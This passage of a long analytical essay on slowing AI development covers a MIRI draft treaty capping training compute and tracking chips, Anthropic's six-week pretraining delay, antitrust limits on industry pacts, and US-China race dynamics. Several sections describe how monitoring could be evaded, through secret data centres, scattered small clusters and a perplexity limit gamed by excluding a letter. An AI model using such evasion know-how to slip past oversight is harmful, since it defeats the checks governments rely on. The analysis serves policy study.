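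Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. They can be introduced again in the next Congress, where Democrats will decide which bills get a hearing. Sanders and Casar would still need to win over many colleagues who have so far shown no interest, and to overcome Trump's veto.

In Britain, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time. Sobel introduced his under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. On these Fridays MPs usually debate only the first few bills listed, and a single MP can block any of the others by shouting "object". According to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*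 (2026), members often propose such bills to raise awareness. Even if the bill fails, Burnham could still grant the letter's other request and use the G20 presidency to seek a treaty.

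## A draft treaty: limits on chips, training and research

If Burnham did seek a treaty, his diplomats could work from a draft that Scher and colleagues, of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, a commentary on each, and a plan for finding the world's AI chips. A shorter version, with the main argument but not the text of the articles, later appeared in the proceedings of a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

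The draft defines superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Like the definition in Sobel's bill, this one depends on what a system could do to people, which nobody could safely test. Inspectors wouldn't need to test it, because the draft treats any unauthorised development that breaks the treaty's limits as an attempt to build a superintelligence.

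### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would join first because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They want every country to join eventually because, if only the United States and China stopped, a developer in a third country might catch up in a couple of years.

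An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would run the agreement by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections, keep registers of chips and propose changes to the limits. If waiting would be dangerous, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Other countries would have a practical reason to join, since members would sell AI chips and chip-making equipment only to one another. But they would have little say over changes to the treaty, because amendments take effect when the council agrees and everyone else can only make recommendations. France or India would be letting the United States and China rewrite its obligations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties even though it favours the nuclear powers, but those powers can't amend it by themselves.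 Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can act quickly, and they leave room for more members.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and could hardly sign a treaty alongside China. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty either, yet it admits international inspectors to its nuclear sites under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan's chip factories.

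### Which training runs would be legal

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with all code and data, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Over 10²³, when the model is older than the treaty | Forbidden |

The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

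According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the treaty's ceiling. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would begin at ten times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low enough that they didn't expect models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and left some room for the methods to improve.

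Existing models would stay legal. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 of them had taken more than 10²⁴ operations to train. Developers had released the weights of many, so nobody could withdraw those models. The stricter limit on further training is meant to stop people from turning an old model into a much stronger one.

### Finding the chips

These limits would achieve little unless governments knew where the chips were. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips at a site declared to the technical body. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors present. Owners of small clusters would move their chips to a bigger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

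Scher and colleagues would begin with the biggest clusters, which could break the rules fastest and are the easiest to find:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Planned date for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot a site with 10,000 chips by its substations and waste heat. Inspectors would also visit other heavy users of electricity, such as aluminium smelters, to check that nobody had secretly converted them into data centres. To find smaller clusters, officials would have to rely on sales records, a legal duty to report, payments to people who hand chips in, and sting operations against dealers.

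The treaty's text gives each member 120 days to gather every cluster above the 16-chip limit, while this plan allows two years for the smallest clusters. Even an honest government would probably miss the treaty's deadline, and its rivals would struggle to tell whether it was late or cheating.

Smuggled chips are a bigger difficulty, because sales records don't show where they ended up. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If there are a million and officials find 99%, the remaining 10,000, gathered in one place, could reach the forbidden level in little more than a day. The number of chips officials miss therefore matters more than the share they find.

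New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed to make them. Inspectors would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site. The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. A country that joined, built factories and then left could go on making chips for much longer.

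The limit of 16 chips makes sense because so few chips train slowly. At 40% of the H100's top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, such a cluster performs

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

or about 2 × 10²³ a year. It would pass the monitoring threshold in 18 days but need about five years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get two years, as in the table, because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which lets the chip work about twice as fast. On either assumption, a cheat with one undeclared cluster would need a lot of patience.

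### Checking what declared chips do

Members could keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to tell that work apart from forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assessed ways to do this. They assumed the cheater would be a government willing to spend billions of dollars, and estimated how long each method would take to prepare.

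| Method | What it would do | Preparation time, estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Count the chips and check their serial numbers | Under a year |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Make large training runs impractical | Under a year |
| Power signatures | Compare a site's power use with that of approved work | Under 2 years |
| Location checks on the chip | Time the chip's replies to servers around the world | 2 to 4 years |
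| Re-running samples of the work | Check that the chips did what the owner declared | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure processor in a tamper-proof case | Watch or restrict the chip from beside it | 2 to 5 years |

Slowing the connections between groups of chips is the most promising method that could be ready soon. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, but a small group of chips can run a finished model to answer questions and send out only text. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. They could check the cables without reading anybody's code. But slow connections might also prevent permitted uses that move more data, such as making video, and new training methods might need less communication.

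Re-running is more thorough. The owner keeps a full record of each job, and inspectors repeat a few pieces of it to see whether they get the same results. They then add up the confirmed work and check that the chips had no time left for a forbidden run. But chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a job that needs 10²⁵ operations in theory may take 50% more in practice. An owner could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the time for something else. The method also needs a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets, and building one might take years.

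The secure processor would be the most flexible, since officials could change its rules remotely. But a year after the 2024 report, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chips and still expected the work to take two to five years.

Until the better methods are ready, inspectors could make up for weak technology with more access. They could live at the site and read the code, which is among an AI company's most valuable secrets. If that didn't satisfy a rival, the owner could switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, but then no one could use those chips.

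### Secret sites and scattered chips

The most serious way to cheat would be for a government to keep a data centre secret. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites or power records would reliably reveal one. A site with 5,000 H100s uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had a capacity above 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than into looking for suspicious buildings.

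The draft also relies on informants to expose secret projects. Such a project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it. Members would have to protect informants from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families. Exposure can still take a long time, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

A member that suspected a secret site could also ask for an inspection, and if the council agreed by consensus, the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own territory, although suspicion between those two is the main problem the treaty has to solve. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger on paper because the suspected country can't refuse, but no member has ever requested an inspection under that rule. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese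 intelligence agencies to do much of the checking themselves. That may be realistic, but someone would still need to go inside any suspicious building the agencies found.

Cheats could also spread the work across many small sites. Sixty undeclared clusters of 16 chips each would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. If they could work together over the internet without losing speed, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but someone would have to detect it. Slow connections would reduce the speed, though perhaps not by enough to stop a government. Scher and Thiergart consider replacing one site of 100,000 chips with 20 sites of 5,000 each, and point out that a state could easily afford to pay 30% more for the run.

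*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) discusses several responses. Governments could limit the memory of undeclared clusters, lower the 16-chip limit, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or use intelligence agencies. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft treaty, concedes that a lower limit would make monitoring more intrusive and that a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

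### How better algorithms weaken the limits

Better algorithms would weaken these limits even if everyone obeyed them. If algorithms improve threefold a year, after three years the same result takes 1/27 as many operations (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). The 16-chip cluster that needed five years to match a run of 10²⁴ operations would then need 67 days.

Scher and colleagues took the threefold rate from a study published in 2024. A newer analysis, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives about sixfold as its central estimate, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

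| Improvement each year | What a fixed budget is worth after three years | Time for 16 chips to match a 10²⁴ run of the first year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times as much | 5 years |
| Threefold | 27 times | 67 days |
| Sixfold | 216 times | 8 days |
| Fiftyfold | 125,000 times | 21 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe, and the range is wide mostly because nobody can measure this well. Small clusters may also gain less than the table suggests. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes could account for most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older kind of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both help more as training runs get bigger. If future discoveries do the same, which nobody can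 guarantee, someone with 16 chips will get only part of the benefit, and a cap on compute will itself slow progress.

The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. To keep up with three years of sixfold annual progress, it would have to cut the training ceiling from 10²⁴ to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below today's monitoring threshold. The cluster limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than a tenth of one, so officials would have to register gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. They propose restricting the research instead.

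### Limiting ideas

The draft would restrict research on making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered sites, and on improving AI chips and their manufacture. A division of the technical body would classify this research as either controlled, which governments would monitor, or prohibited, which members could not fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would be unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities.

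Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but think the treaty would fail without them. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady yearly progress. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of seven, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. There is some precedent for controlling ideas. Since 1946 American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. No court has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued a magazine that planned to explain the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case, which might have settled the question.

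*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures for checking compliance with limits on research. At organisations able to do forbidden work, AI systems would screen all code, and foreign auditors might work in the building full time. Staff might have monitoring software on their computers, or work in secure rooms without their phones. They would register projects in advance and submit results for review before publishing. Elsewhere, officials could interview researchers, search their homes and files under an international warrant, or give them lie detector tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable. Classifiers would scan requests to AI models to catch anyone using them for forbidden research.

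This is a lot of surveillance for people who may have done nothing wrong. Scher estimates that there are probably thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, but the software that reads users' questions would affect far more people. He warns that governments could use some of the measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that well-meaning officials could damage permitted work by applying the rules badly. Automated checks that report only violations would protect privacy better than human readers, but the authorities would still decide what counts as a violation.

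How much the treaty would hinder science depends on where officials drew a line that Scher deliberately leaves open. The list of approved methods for training runs above 10²² operations also covers training after the first stage, so an alignment method meant to succeed RLHF would have to be on the list before anyone could test it on a model of moderate size. Officials might hesitate to add it, since a method that makes models more obedient can also make them more useful. Theoretical work and the study of existing models should be much less affected. The treaty would restrict some of the research that dripgrind's successors distrust, although the halt is meant partly to give alignment researchers more time.

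The treaty's chance of success depends on how much forbidden work people can do in secret. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s, which is half of what the treaty lets anyone keep undeclared. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, which need chips that inspectors watch. If inspectors checked every big training run for unfamiliar methods, a secret team could invent new methods but would have trouble using them.

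Most people also obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, 10% of the effort would reduce sixfold yearly progress to about 1.2-fold. After three years, the 16-chip cluster would still need almost three years to match the original ceiling, instead of eight days. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because the remaining researchers could pursue the most promising ideas first. Even so, an imperfect ban on research would protect the training limits far better than no ban.

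Automating AI research could undo this. Companies are trying to do it, and Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement starts. A secret project would then need chips and a capable model, but hardly any people who might defect. Officials could no longer let members run every existing model freely. They would have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, which would be much harder because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Destroying the model wouldn't be enough, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

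For these reasons Scher is still unsure whether countries could verify limits on research. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, and that whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find them. He would also consider paying informants. The American financial regulator gives informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty includes no such payments, because some governments might see them as bribes for citizens to betray their country.

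### Force, and countries that stay out

A member accused of breaking the rules would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. Each member would decide how to punish people and companies under its own laws.

As a last resort, the draft allows what it calls Protective Actions. A member with "credible evidence" that someone is building a superintelligence, whether in a member country or outside the treaty, could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The attacker would have to keep the action proportionate, explain it in public and stop once the threat had gone, and it could not occupy territory permanently. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

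Scher and colleagues admit that many treaties do not state such threats. They state theirs because they think a threat is more likely to deter potential violators who understand it, and because written conditions make abuse harder. They cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Barnett answers the worry that leaders would lack the nerve to act by arguing that anyone frightened enough to halt their own country's AI would probably be frightened enough to stop someone else's.

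These precedents are less reassuring than they look. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but Russia does, and a strike on a data centre there could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, and no one bombed it. The promise not to retaliate would bind only members, and a country that had never signed would regard the attack as an act of war. The proposal relies on the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but the Charter refers to a country that has suffered an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far it allows striking first.

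The draft also lets a member attack before anyone else has examined its evidence. That evidence could be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and since it works by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. A better text would require independent inspectors to examine the evidence before an attack whenever there was time, though a government that expected human extinction within days would not wait for them.

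Members would have to consider force less often if countries outside the treaty lacked the means to build a superintelligence. The draft treaty therefore relies mainly on denying them chips and chip-making machines. Those countries could still rent computing power from members, but inspectors would monitor its use. Withholding this hardware should work against most countries, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. It won't recover chips that countries already own, and Barnett reports that the number in smaller countries is growing quickly. Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger and see the two superpowers agree. That is plausible for countries that depend on American or Chinese trade, but the superpowers would have to persuade each other first.

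### How the limits would end

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits when alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years, experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments have strong controls against misuse. A single project under global supervision might then carefully build a superintelligence. They think this could take decades.

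The condition about misuse matters because solving alignment would make the technology more attractive to anyone who wanted power. The authors expect that without a treaty a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and that between one and ten people might end up controlling it. Critics object that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. The authors accept that risk but consider it smaller than the risk of letting a few people own an obedient superintelligence. The comparison is fair if somebody would otherwise build one soon. If superintelligence is a long way off, people would live under surveillance for decades before it was needed.

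A country could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. It could still face sabotage or attack afterwards if it tried to build a superintelligence. No government determined to race ahead would willingly give up its chips first, so a withdrawal by the United States or China would probably end the treaty. The paper mentions a stronger safeguard that the draft treaty leaves out, in which each superpower could permanently shut down the other's data centres with switches built into them.

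Ending the limits by agreement could be just as difficult. The council would have to amend the treaty by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after the other was satisfied that superintelligence was safe. A country that expected to lose the race to build it once the ban ended would have a reason to keep doubting that it was safe.

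## Slowing down without a treaty

No government has signed anything like MIRI's draft, so for now any slowdown depends on what companies and governments do without a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that his company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

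### What Anthropic stopped

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei explaining that the classifiers meant to catch misuse weren't yet good enough for more capable models. This goes further than the split between Fable and Mythos, since the public gets no new frontier model until the classifiers improve.

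The third measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human guidance. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved.

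Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is a sacrifice. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a sham after such a public statement. Investors didn't seem worried. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. But rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough at Anthropic had circulated over the weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise.

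Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this position with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds quickly, but only 60% when a rival does, then stopping alone lowers the chance of a good outcome. But every company's leaders can believe that AI is safer in their hands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race, which the commenter's numbers leave out.

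### Why six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of the delay by using its model of AI progress to simulate the future with and without the delay and compare when AI reaches a given ability. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

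The figure is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better algorithms during the six weeks, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given them. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Going without it for 42 days would then lose the company 42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days of progress.

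Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call the unused discoveries an overhang. A company that starts training again can apply them all at once and catch up quickly. They also think post-training might be enough to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. If so, a limit on pretraining would not prevent the next stage.

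A waiting period does more because it applies to every new model and directly restricts the use of AI to improve AI, but the delay is still shorter than one might expect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model and explain that during each wait researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead cap the share of compute that companies use for capabilities research and have auditors check how the compute is used. In their example of a company today, that share is 64%.

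| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 37 days for superintelligence |
| 60-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 126 days for superintelligence |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself |

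The estimated delay is not precise to the day. In August the group's most bullish forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that superhuman AI researchers would arrive before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought 2027 likely (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). A group whose dates move by about a year in three months can't distinguish a delay of two days from one of five. But the estimated delay would stay small under most assumptions, as long as research continues and the new model is only a modest improvement on the old one.

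Days of delay are also a poor measure of what Anthropic says it wanted the time for. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the danger of misuse falls even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. But the delay gives alignment researchers very little extra time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is just as dismissive of the 14-day wait. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 85 when he needs to stop.

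### Limits that each company adopts for itself

A company would lose less by slowing down if its rivals did the same. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies set common limits on perplexity and promise not to cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own figures, which labs rarely share.

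Perplexity measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)]

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word of a test passage, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on for all N words. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum.

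A floor on perplexity is more objective than a company's own judgment that its model is safe, but Larsen and colleagues show a way to cheat. A model that never used the letter Z would give zero probability to every word containing it, so its perplexity would be infinite, and it could be extremely capable and still satisfy any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Kaplan points out that perplexity also doesn't account for reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limits if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

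### The antitrust problem

Pachocki proposed that each company adopt the limits individually. That matters legally because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to agree to restrain trade, and an agreement to produce less is a standard example. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging, according to the Associated Press, that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI. The weekend before, Amodei (2026) had called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

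The claim looks weak on the public evidence. Courts require proof of an agreement, and rivals who say similar things haven't necessarily made one. Companies can also legally lobby together for a law that restrains them all. Anthropic released a stronger model seven weeks after the suit, which is hard to reconcile with a pact to slow down.

A real pact would be at much greater legal risk, even if its purpose was safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics forbade competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

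Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. They have good reason to be wary, because an exemption broad enough for an agreed slowdown could also help the leading companies keep out newcomers. Karpf observes that the man asking for a slowdown is currently ahead in the race.

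But guidance only indicates what officials are likely to prosecute. Private customers could still sue for three times their losses, and the plaintiffs in September were customers. Guidance might be enough to let companies compare safety methods, but a joint delay in training would be legally safer if Congress exempted the agreement or imposed the same delay on everyone. Anthropic's delay avoids the problem because the company acted alone, but it also loses ground to competitors for that reason.

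### What Washington and Beijing have promised

Companies and their employees have also asked governments to act. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development.

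In September, by contrast, Trump described superintelligence as a contest, telling the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A year earlier, the journalist Maria Ressa had announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. Its signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on AI uses and behaviours that should never be allowed. With less than a month left, the United States and China have published no such agreement.

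The United States and China have begun to talk, however. In September the White House announced a dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which is listed in a White House fact sheet on that month's Chinese state visit. It is a modest but useful commitment, because a government whose AI agents break into foreign computers needs a way to explain that it didn't order an attack.

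It is less clear what Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments recorded the agreement in their published accounts.

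None of these statements, written or spoken, limits the training of AI in either country.

### Would restraint hand China the lead?

Amodei believes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If he is right and China keeps its pace, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. A pause of several years would leave China far ahead.

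Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks a lead measured in months understates the American advantage, because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. More chips allow more experiments and, as AI takes over research, more AI researchers. Epoch AI similarly estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

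Parrack considers the objection that the advantage is smaller if China's government pools its country's compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies split the American total equally, each would have 2.25 times as much compute as a united Chinese project. Export controls could also fail, or Huawei could improve its chips faster than expected. In December DeepSeek said that one of its models was already serving substantial live traffic on Huawei's newest chips.

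On the other hand, China's pace depends partly on America's. Lifland and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. A slowdown would therefore reduce America's lead by less than a simple comparison of dates suggests, although it wouldn't stop Chinese researchers from making their own discoveries.

China's stated commitment to human control is compatible with racing, because a government that wants to win also wants to control what it builds. The commitment is therefore weak evidence that China would slow down, though it gives American negotiators a starting point. The United States can probably accept a delay of some months without China. Lifland thinks a delay of many years is necessary to make the risk very small, and that would require China's cooperation. He would pause AI research as soon as possible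 to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate, and resume slowly only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

### The race as a game

Game theory makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the United States and China each choose once whether to hold back or race to superintelligence. If both hold back, each gets 5 points. A country that wins the race gets 10, and the loser gets −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. If the machine escapes control, both get −100. The points are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

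| | Points if the winner is sure to control its machine (US, China) | Points if there is a 10% chance of losing control (US, China) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain themselves | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only the US races | 10, −10 | −1, −19 |
| Only China races | −10, 10 | −19, −1 |
| Both race | 0, 0 | −10, −10 |

When control is certain, a country does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing gets it 10 instead of 5 if the other holds back, and 0 instead of −10 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 0, though each would get 5 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual restraint isn't stable without an outside penalty for cheating.

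A 10% risk changes the choice. A country that broke away from mutual restraint would now expect −1 instead of 5, so neither has a reason to break away. With a probability p of losing control, racing alone is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

which is less than 5 when p is above about 4.5%. But mutual racing is stable as well, because a country that expects its rival to race does better to join in (−10) than to stand aside (−19). Each side has to trust the other to hold back, and that is where a hotline, a public pause or inspections could help. If a second racer made both sides careless enough to raise the risk from 10% to 20%, joining in would be worth −20, and even a country that expected its rival to race should hold back.

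The outcome depends on the risk that each government believes in. Trump's remark at the United Nations fits the first column, and the campaigners' claim that nobody could control a superintelligence fits the second. If alignment research reduces the risk in this example from 10% to 2%, racing alone becomes worth 7.8 points and mutual restraint breaks down, even though any race that followed would be safer than before.

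The table leaves out time. Countries that can watch each other and respond may restrain themselves even in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats gains only until the other side notices. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 without a treaty, and the halt lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it tested a bomb two days later. One round of tests didn't give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, so the United States could still respond with its own tests within weeks. A country could respond in the same way to a rival that trained one forbidden model, as long as the model wasn't already a superintelligence.

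## How funders have weighed dual use

Private donors pay for much of the independent research on AI safety and for most of the campaign against superintelligence. They must decide what to do about dual use each time they make a grant, so they can't wait for a treaty to settle the question. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell was one of the first to discuss the problem on the record, a few months before dripgrind explained why he wouldn't give money to SIAI.

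### Inventions that SIAI would not sell

In February 2011 SIAI was spending about $500,000 a year and had raised somewhat more than that over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Karnofsky told its staff he wanted to see an impressive achievement, such as a patent or a product people would buy. They replied that publishing knowledge "with general applicability for building AGI" could be dangerous and work against their mission of seeing a Friendly AI built before an unfriendly one.

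Karnofsky doubted that the risks outweighed the benefits. If SIAI had unique insights, he said, it should be able to turn some of them into products in "benign areas" such as speech recognition and translation. Selling these products would bring in money and prestige, and would give the institute a way to judge its work other than its own intuitions.

Translation turned out to be an unlucky example, because the transformer, which language models now rely on, first appeared in a 2017 paper by Google researchers on machine translation. Nobody could have known this in 2011, but it supports SIAI's view that useful ideas about intelligence seldom stay in one area. Karnofsky was right about accountability, though, because outsiders can't tell an institute that keeps its best ideas secret from one that has none.

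SIAI was less cautious about introductions. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to Thiel, who became the company's first investor. The introduction may well have sped up AI more than any translation program SIAI could have sold, although founders that good would probably have found the money elsewhere.

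### A greedy user with a very good map

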